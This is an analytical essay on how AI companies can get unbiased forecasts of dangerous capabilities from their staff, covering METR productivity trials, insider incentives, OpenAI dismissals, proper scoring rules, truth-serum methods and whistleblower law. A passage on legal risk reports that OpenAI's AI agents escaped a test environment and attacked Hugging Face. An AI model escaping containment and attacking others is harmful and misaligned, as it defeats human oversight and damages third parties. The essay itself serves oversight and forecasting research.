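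They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took them 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

Outside experts did worse. Machine-learning experts, some of whom worked at frontier AI companies, predicted that AI would reduce the time by 38%, and economists predicted 39%. Both groups knew the study's design and the kind of projects involved. This is one of the few resolved forecasts that included company staff, but it concerned ordinary programming, and the published average combines their predictions with those of academics.

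The trial is a poor guide to how much AI helps programmers now, because the tools have become much better. METR tried to repeat it, starting in August 2025, with 57 developers. The ten who had taken part before were about 18% faster with AI, but the interval ran from 38% faster to 9% slower. The 47 new recruits were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower.

METR (2026) considers these results unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. Suppose AI halves the time for 40 of a developer's 100 one-hour tasks and makes no difference to the other 60. The true saving is 20%, but the measured saving is zero if the developer keeps those 40 tasks out of the experiment. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably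 discouraged participation too.

### What Anthropic's staff reported

In August 2025, Anthropic asked 132 of its engineers and researchers how AI affected their own work. On average they reported a 50% gain in productivity, up from 20% a year earlier, and 14% said their productivity had more than doubled. Yet more than half said they could "fully delegate" only up to a fifth of their work.

Anthropic (2025) notes that its engineers merged 67% more code changes per day after adopting its coding tool, which roughly fits the 50% gain that staff reported. This support is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory. But people can split the same work into more changes, a problem that Becker and colleagues designed METR's trial to avoid. Anthropic acknowledges the trial and replies that its staff may have learned to give AI the tasks it does well. That could be true, but a survey alone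 can't distinguish skilled delegators from people who misjudge how much time AI saves them, because both report a gain.

The staff also said that 27% of their AI-assisted work was work nobody would otherwise have done, such as building dashboards. They used AI in 59% of their work, so this extra work made up about 16% of the total. If it had no value, the 50% gain would shrink to about 26%.

In early 2026, a larger survey by METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers separately about the speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but estimated that the value of their work rose by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. Both answers can be right if some of the extra work is less valuable. For example, if someone does three months' tasks in one month, but two of those months' tasks are dashboards worth a fifth as much as their usual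 work, they have tripled their speed but produced only 1 + 2 × 0.2, or 1.4, times the value.

METR doubts some of the answers. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could check the public output of two of them and is confident that both exaggerated. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew about the trial and had corrected for it. They may also have overcorrected, or they may do work that AI helps with less.

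Anthropic reported that by mid-2026 its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from this figure that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output, assuming that each line is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree. Even if Kwa is right, the employees who reported gains in 2025 may not have judged them accurately at the time.

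### Why one correction won't fix both errors

The trial might suggest that an analyst should mark down whatever insiders say about AI. Applied to a forecast, that could make things worse.

An engineer might believe that AI has made them 1.5 times as productive and expect that to rise to 1.6 times in a year, when the true figures are 1.2 now and 2.4 in a year. The engineer overestimates the current effect by a quarter and underestimates next year's by a third. If an analyst measures only the first error and scales the forecast down to correct for it, the forecast falls from 1.6 to 1.28, which is further from 2.4.

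The two errors can have different causes. People judging how much AI speeds up work today have to imagine how long the same work would have taken without it, and most never find out. People forecasting a capability have to extend a trend and guess whether progress will accelerate or stall. Someone could be good at one and bad at the other, so a company needs seed questions on each. It would need both skills to apply Anthropic's current threshold for AI research, which covers observed and expected progress.

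### Do insiders know better?

There is almost no direct evidence on whether rank-and-file insiders can forecast dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's threshold surveys come closest, but nobody checked the answers by giving the models a junior researcher's job. The 421 people who forecast OpenAI's risk ratings were mostly followers of an AI newsletter, and LEAP's published medians don't separate company employees from other experts. The laboratory trial of novices did test a dangerous capability, but its forecasters were superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists.

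The case for insiders therefore rests mostly on their access and on their leaders' forecasting record. Access should help them make predictions about models that already exist. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos before METR published the model's time horizon, so they could have known that the LEAP panel's forecast for the end of 2026 was too low. This advantage is probably smaller for forecasts further ahead, because staff can't test models that the company hasn't trained yet.

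The leaders' record is harder to interpret because people who expect rapid progress are more likely to found or join an AI company, and they will look well informed whenever progress is rapid. Suppose a leader with real foresight would be roughly right in 90% of 18-month periods, while a habitual optimist would be right only in the fast ones, which make up half. If the two were equally likely at the start, one roughly correct forecast would raise the probability of real foresight only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 64%. Ten leaders who read the same internal results and talk to one another also don't provide ten independent tests. The AI Forecast Ledger also lists an earlier optimistic prediction that failed, in which the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said AI would make radiologists obsolete.

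The 421 survey respondents are another reason for doubt, because they forecast FrontierMath results for the end of 2025 almost perfectly, apparently without any inside information. Expecting fast progress may have been enough. But respondents who thought human-level AI would arrive by 2030 did no better than those who thought it would take longer, so a company can't pick good forecasters just by asking who expects AI soonest.

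A company could run a fairer test with little effort. Its staff could answer each new set of LEAP questions and give their answers to an outside evaluator to hold until the questions resolve. The test should include some questions about models already in training and some about models two years away. If staff beat the panel only on the questions about models in training, the company would know roughly how far ahead their access improves their forecasts.

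## Incentives that bias insiders, and ways to counter them

Staff have little reason to misreport their forecasts of next month's benchmark scores, but a forecast about a dangerous capability can delay a product. Many of the forecasters own shares in the company that sells the product and may understate the probability to avoid a delay, while others would welcome a delay and may overstate it.

### Reasons to give a low number

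A high estimate can oblige a company to add expensive safeguards or hold back a model, and the insider who gives it may work closely with the person whose project it stops.

The insider may also lose money. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, its 5,300 employees held shares worth an estimated $232 billion, or roughly $44 million each (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over*). A typical employee probably has much less, because at least 400 early hires have $100 million or more. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading, and can sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings. An employee who plans to sell then would not want a launch delayed before that. One who plans to keep the shares for ten years also has to consider how a catastrophe would affect the price, so equity gives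 some people a reason for caution.

Staff elsewhere are in a similar position. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, went public in June 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects OpenAI to go public in 2027.

A written estimate can also become evidence in court. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and California later sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous" without proper oversight. No court has tested that claim yet, but company lawyers can foresee a prosecutor citing a survey in which staff had put the danger at 40% as evidence of what the company knew. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, so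 a company that avoids asking its staff still faces legal risk.

High estimates can also draw political criticism. In October 2026, Senator Bernie Moreno asked how Anthropic could invite Americans to invest while warning that its product might lead to their extinction. *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026) reports that Moreno's letter cited Amodei's 25% chance of AI going very badly. The letter also quoted Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic safety researcher, who had put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at over 10%. Both are forecasts of harm rather than capability, but an employee who read the letter might hesitate to give any alarming number.

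### Reasons to give a high number

AI companies sell capability, so a high estimate can be good for business. Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the core business plan as using AI to build better AI, with Anthropic expecting to lose to its rivals if it can't. If so, a forecast that AI will soon automate research is good news for shareholders, even though it also brings stronger safeguards. Mowshowitz also thinks the prospectus plays down the danger "quite a lot". An insider who wanted to please investors would therefore give a high probability of the capability and a low probability of harm, so an analyst who adjusted both in the same direction would get one of them wrong.

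Recruitment and prestige also push insiders' estimates upward, since talented researchers want to work on the most powerful models, and an engineer who has spent a year on an agent would like it to matter. Safety researchers have a different reason to give high estimates, because a frightening forecast helps them argue for more staff and computing power. No public case shows a safety team inflating an estimate to get more resources.

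Some insiders openly want development to slow down. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni about their dismissal from the company, reports that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. We can't tell from the signatures whether the signatories give high estimates because they want a slowdown or want a slowdown because their estimates are high.

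The public now suspects that even resignations are advertising. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, saying that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", and denied that his resignation was a marketing stunt. He left after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, and so had nothing more to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", as he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. Giving up the shares is good evidence that he was sincere, though he could still be wrong. He also still held equity in OpenAI, a previous employer, and a determined critic could cite that as a motive too. This is a reason not to settle disagreements about estimates by listing people's motives.

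### Who stays, and what they may say

People who expect rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company, and people who become very worried are more likely to leave. Suppose 80 of 100 employees put the probability of some danger at 5% and the other 20 put it at 40%, for an average of 12%. If half of the worried group resigns, the average among those who remain drops to 8.9%, although nobody has changed their mind.

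Loyalty is harder to measure. Most people like their colleagues, and many think their own company is more careful than its competitors. They may even feel that a low estimate is the responsible answer, since a delay could hand the lead to a less careful company. Coxon told Mills that paranoia about OpenAI and China sometimes seemed excessive and could help to justify pushing ahead, but had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up. Some insiders speak out despite their loyalty. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet.

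In May 2024, Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company or disclose that the agreements existed. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later led the AI 2027 project, refused anyway, expecting to lose about $1.7 million. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and said he hadn't known about the provision. Vox then published company documents with Altman's signature that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

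If employees learned of the terms only as they left, the terms can't have much affected the answers they gave while employed. The terms would have mattered more to an outsider seeking a former employee's candid estimate.

A month later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (reprinted by VentureBeat). They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). As well as non-disparagement terms, they objected to broad confidentiality agreements that stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

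### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It has not published the details. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI also described a pattern of misconduct and did not connect it with METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

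The three give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI gave its reason only orally, and that the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. Wang says the stated reason was access to an executive's email, which the company had granted for recruiting and failed to remove when Wang asked. According to the letter, Wang opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning readable to the people who monitor them. According to the letter, Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing material and kept managers informed. All three deny leaking a story about OpenAI's models to the press.

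Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence and the three people it dismissed have an obvious interest in their own version. A company must be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and outside evaluation depends on staff handling secrets well. But Korbak and colleagues write that people at OpenAI are now guessing what is allowed. An employee who isn't sure whether they can speak frankly with an evaluator may say less, even if OpenAI had excellent reasons for all three dismissals.

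### From motive to effect

None of these cases shows that incentives changed anyone's estimate. That would require knowing what the same people would have said without the shares, the contract or the fear of losing their job. Anthropic's follow-up to its Opus 4.6 survey comes closest, but METR saw no reason to suspect strong pressure in that case.

Better evidence that a stake can change people's estimates comes from outside AI. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995), students played the two sides in a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. They guessed how much a judge had awarded, up to $100,000, and earned a bonus for guessing well. The plaintiffs' guesses were about $18,600 higher than the defendants' when students learned their side before reading the evidence, and about $6,900 higher when they learned it afterwards.

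The students gained nothing by guessing wrong, so they were probably not lying. Being on one side seems to have changed how they read the evidence. An insider could read a test result with the same bias, and insiders always know their side before they read it.

A company could measure some of these effects on its own staff. It could randomly ask half of them to answer under their own names and the other half to answer anonymously to an outsider. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, then with 100 people in each half, the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 2 points, and a gap of 6 points would be hard to dismiss as luck. With eight people in each half, the standard error is 7.5 points and the same gap would mean very little. (Nobody can randomise who owns shares, so this would measure fear of the boss but not greed.)

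### What a bonus for accuracy can buy

One way to oppose these motives is to pay people for accuracy. Suppose the company pays each forecaster $1,000 × (1 − Brier score). This is a proper scoring rule, so honesty earns the most on average, but dishonesty is cheap. An employee who believes 30% and says 10% loses

$1,000 × (0.3 − 0.1)² = $40

in expectation. Saying 1% instead of 3% costs 40 cents.

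Now suppose the employee owns $10 million of shares, and a delay would reduce their value by 1%, or $100,000. If each percentage point taken off the employee's estimate lowers the probability of a delay by 0.1 percentage points, each point is worth $100 to the employee. Saying 0% instead of 30% gains the employee $3,000 and costs $90.

A larger bonus would help, but it has to be very large. With a maximum bonus of B dollars, shading by s points gains 100s dollars and costs B × (s/100)², so the most profitable amount of shading is

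s = 500,000/B.

To keep that down to one percentage point, the company would have to offer each insider $500,000, or up to $8 million per question for a panel of sixteen.

I have assumed an employee who cares only about money, and plenty of people would tell the truth for nothing.

A modest bonus can still be worth paying, because it encourages busy people to take a question seriously. But it won't make someone with large holdings answer honestly, and it doesn't correct sincere bias, as the students' bonuses showed.

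Nor does paying for accuracy on seed questions solve the problem, since an employee can answer those honestly and shade only the target.

### When a warning prevents the event

Scoring also fails if the forecast affects the outcome. Suppose an insider thinks a model in training has a 30% chance of gaining a dangerous capability by June. The company will pause training if the estimate is above 15%, and a pause would cut the chance to 3%.

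| Stated probability | What the company does | Actual chance | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | Continues | 30% | 0.24 |
| 16% | Pauses | 3% | 0.05 |
| 30% | Pauses | 3% | 0.10 |

No forecast can be correct if a forecast of 15% or less makes the true probability 30% and a higher one makes it 3%. An insider who says 30% is right about the danger that would follow a low forecast, but gets twice the penalty of one who says 16%.

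The company could instead ask for two probabilities, one for if it pauses and one for if it continues, and score whichever applies. But if it pauses, it can never score the second probability, which justified the pause, so an employee who wants a pause could put it at 99% without penalty. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows that the company can restore the incentive by occasionally deciding at random, so that every forecast has some chance of being scored. This is acceptable when choosing between two advertisements, but a company that believed a model was dangerous could hardly keep training it because of a random draw.

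It is more practical to score people on an outcome the decision won't affect, such as the result of a test that an evaluator will run on the current model whatever the panel says.

### Rewarding people for predicting one another

For some questions the truth never becomes known, so answers can't be scored against it. Peer prediction instead scores each person's answer against a colleague's.

Suppose a company asks ten insiders whether there is at least a 10% chance that its model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon. Everyone agrees beforehand that the internal evidence is equally likely to be worrying or mild. Of the staff who look at it, 60% will privately think "yes" if it is worrying and 20% if it is mild.

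An insider who thinks "yes" should put the probability that the evidence is worrying at 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75%, and so expect 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20%, or 50%, of colleagues to agree. By the same reasoning, an insider who thinks "no" should expect only 33% of colleagues to think "yes". People's own opinions therefore affect what they should expect others to say.

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) use this in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*. With the numbers above, their method works as follows:

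1. Each insider privately answers "yes" or "no".
2. The analyst turns each "yes" into a 50% forecast that a randomly chosen colleague will also say "yes", and each "no" into a 33% forecast.
3. The analyst gives that forecast a Brier score based on what the colleague actually said, and pays more for lower scores.

If colleagues answer honestly, an insider who thinks "yes" expects a score of 0.25 for saying "yes" and 0.28 for saying "no". One who thinks "no" expects 0.22 for saying "no" and 0.25 for saying "yes". Lower scores are better, so honesty is best in both cases, but by only 0.03.

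However, the staff can do better by all saying "no", so the company would be paying them to agree on the reassuring answer. Lower scores are better, and each person's 33% forecast would be scored against a colleague's "no", giving 0.33², or 0.11. Honest answers would average 0.23.

In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues ran a peer-prediction game online with real people and found that players learned to coordinate on uninformative answers. Most players who were instead paid a fixed amount told the truth.

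### The Bayesian truth serum

Peer prediction requires the analyst to know figures such as the 60% and 20% in advance. Drazen Prelec (2004) removed that requirement in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data*. Respondents give their own answer and also predict what share of the group will give each answer. A respondent who answers k scores

ln(x_k/ȳ_k) + Σ_j x_j ln(y_j/x_j),

where x is the actual share giving an answer, y is the respondent's own prediction of that share, and ȳ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. The first part rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. The second part rewards accurate predictions, and is zero for a perfect one and negative otherwise.

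Suppose six of the ten insiders say "yes" and predict that 50% will, while four say "no" and predict that 33% will say "yes".

1. The geometric mean of the predictions for "yes" is 0.5^0.6 × 0.333^0.4, or 42.5%. For "no" it is 56.1%.
2. "Yes" was more common than predicted, so it earns ln(0.6/0.425), or 0.34. "No" earns ln(0.4/0.561), or −0.34.
3. Predicting 50% when the answer was 60% costs 0.02, and predicting 33% costs 0.15.
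4. Each person who said "yes" scores 0.32 in total, and each person who said "no" scores −0.49.

Prelec's method rewards honesty because people who hold an opinion usually expect it to be more common than other people do. An insider who thinks "yes" should therefore expect the rest of the group to underestimate how many will say "yes". Prelec's proof assumes a large group whose members would interpret the same evidence in the same way, but ten employees are a small group.

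The truth serum has had some success with embarrassing questions. John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) asked about 2,000 psychologists whether they had engaged in dubious research practices, and offered some of them donations to charity based on their truth-serum scores. Of those offered donations, 1.7% admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others. So few people admitted it that the difference could be due to chance, but it is in the direction we would expect if the scoring encourages honesty.

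Insiders can still collude. If all ten say "no" and predict that everyone will, each scores zero. Scores in this version always add up to zero, so honest answers would also average zero and the group loses nothing by lying. One insider could earn a high score by answering "yes", but would have to want the score more than the release.

Shared bias is worse because it requires no coordination. Both methods can at best reveal what insiders believe, so if all ten insiders have read the same flawed evaluation and sincerely think "no", both methods will reward them for saying so.

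The second question is worth asking even without payment. An employee who is afraid to say "yes" may still be willing to predict that 40% of colleagues think the answer is yes. If many employees make such predictions but very few say "yes" themselves, analysts should suspect that people are holding back.

### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability. Traders profit by correcting a price they think is wrong, without having to contradict anyone in a meeting.

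Google opened an internal market in 2005, with play money that employees could turn into prizes. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) studied it along with markets at Ford and an unnamed company. The markets' mean squared errors were up to 25% lower than those of the companies' own experts. The main flaw was that Google's prices were too optimistic about outcomes good for the company. The bias shrank over time, and experienced traders tended to bet against it.

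An earlier study of the same market found that new employees were especially optimistic, and that optimism increased after Google's share price rose. This comes closer to showing that incentives bias estimates than anything from the AI companies, because the estimates rose with the share price and turned out to be too high. But a rising price may just have put people in a good mood, so the finding doesn't show that anyone was protecting their shares. Employees who sat near one another also traded alike, so the market had fewer independent opinions than traders.

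A prediction market would suit questions about test scores and release dates better than questions about weapons. It can't pay out if nobody ever learns the answer. The whole staff would also see from its price that somebody had seen an alarming result, and that result may be secret. And someone with $10 million in shares could afford to lose a few thousand dollars keeping a price low, at least until colleagues noticed they could profit by betting the other way.

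Public prediction markets raise a different problem, because employees can profit from confidential information. In February 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using it on prediction markets such as Polymarket. Such trades can make a price more accurate, but they leak secrets and take money from other traders. They can also give an employee a reason to change the outcome. For example, an engineer who has bet that a model won't be released by March could delay the release to fix another bug. A company should therefore ask panellists about their bets as well as their shares.

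### Protecting people who answer

Other remedies leave the rewards alone and change who sees the answers, or what can happen to the person who gave them.

| Measure | Pressure it reduces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous answers | Fear of managers and colleagues | Nobody can question the person or hold them to the estimate |
| An outside body runs the survey and keeps the raw answers | Management's influence over wording, follow-up and reporting | More people learn company secrets |
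| A commitment to publish, made before anyone answers | The temptation to bury a bad result | Competitors, investors and politicians read the results |
| Legal protection for whistleblowers | Fear of dismissal | Employees can take some secrets to the authorities |

Anonymity does nothing about equity, since an anonymous shareholder still owns the shares. It may even make shading easier, because nobody will remember who said 1%. The outside body can reduce this cost by keeping the names to itself. It could then question people about their evidence, score them over several years, and report whether those with more shares gave lower estimates. (Early hires own more and may also know more, so a difference wouldn't prove bias.)

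Staff who don't trust the outside body either can use a method that hides their true answer from everyone. Each person secretly tosses a coin, says "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails. A "yes" therefore doesn't reveal what that person thinks. If 60 of 100 people say "yes", about 50 did so because of the coin. The other 10 come from the roughly 50 who told the truth, so an estimated 20% of the staff think "yes". Even with 100 people, the standard error is about 10 percentage points, so the method is useless for a panel of sixteen.

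An outside body's independence is limited by its access. With the raw answers to the Opus 4.6 survey, METR could have checked for itself how they changed after the follow-up. An outside body would also need a contract that the company can't cancel after a bad result. Korbak and colleagues worry that OpenAI may use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving evaluators less access. Executives might also start to treat the outsiders' number as the decision, so the company should still have to name the person who decided to release the model.

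Publication works best if the company gives up its veto before it knows the answers. METR's agreement for the February 2026 review let Anthropic remove sensitive passages, and METR could reveal whether Anthropic had done so. METR wants future agreements to keep that right and drop the general veto. Besides exposing secrets, publication can also make answers less candid, because an employee who expects a senator to read them may soften them. Releasing the individual probabilities without names or job titles would help. A listed company must also consider its share price, and would probably need to release the figures to all investors at once.

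California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees who report a breach of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

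The law covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may not protect contractors or ordinary engineers who notice something alarming. (Other California law protects employees in general who report illegal acts, but a dangerous capability needn't be illegal.) This law protects disclosures to the state Attorney General, federal authorities, and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem, but not to a private evaluator such as METR.

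SB 53 also protects employees who have found a danger better than those who can only estimate its probability. An employee who puts the chance of a dangerous capability at 5% can't easily know whether that counts as a specific and substantial danger. A company could remove much of that doubt by promising in writing not to punish anyone for a probability they give in a survey, and by listing what staff may tell an outside evaluator. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI for rules on what staff can share with evaluators.
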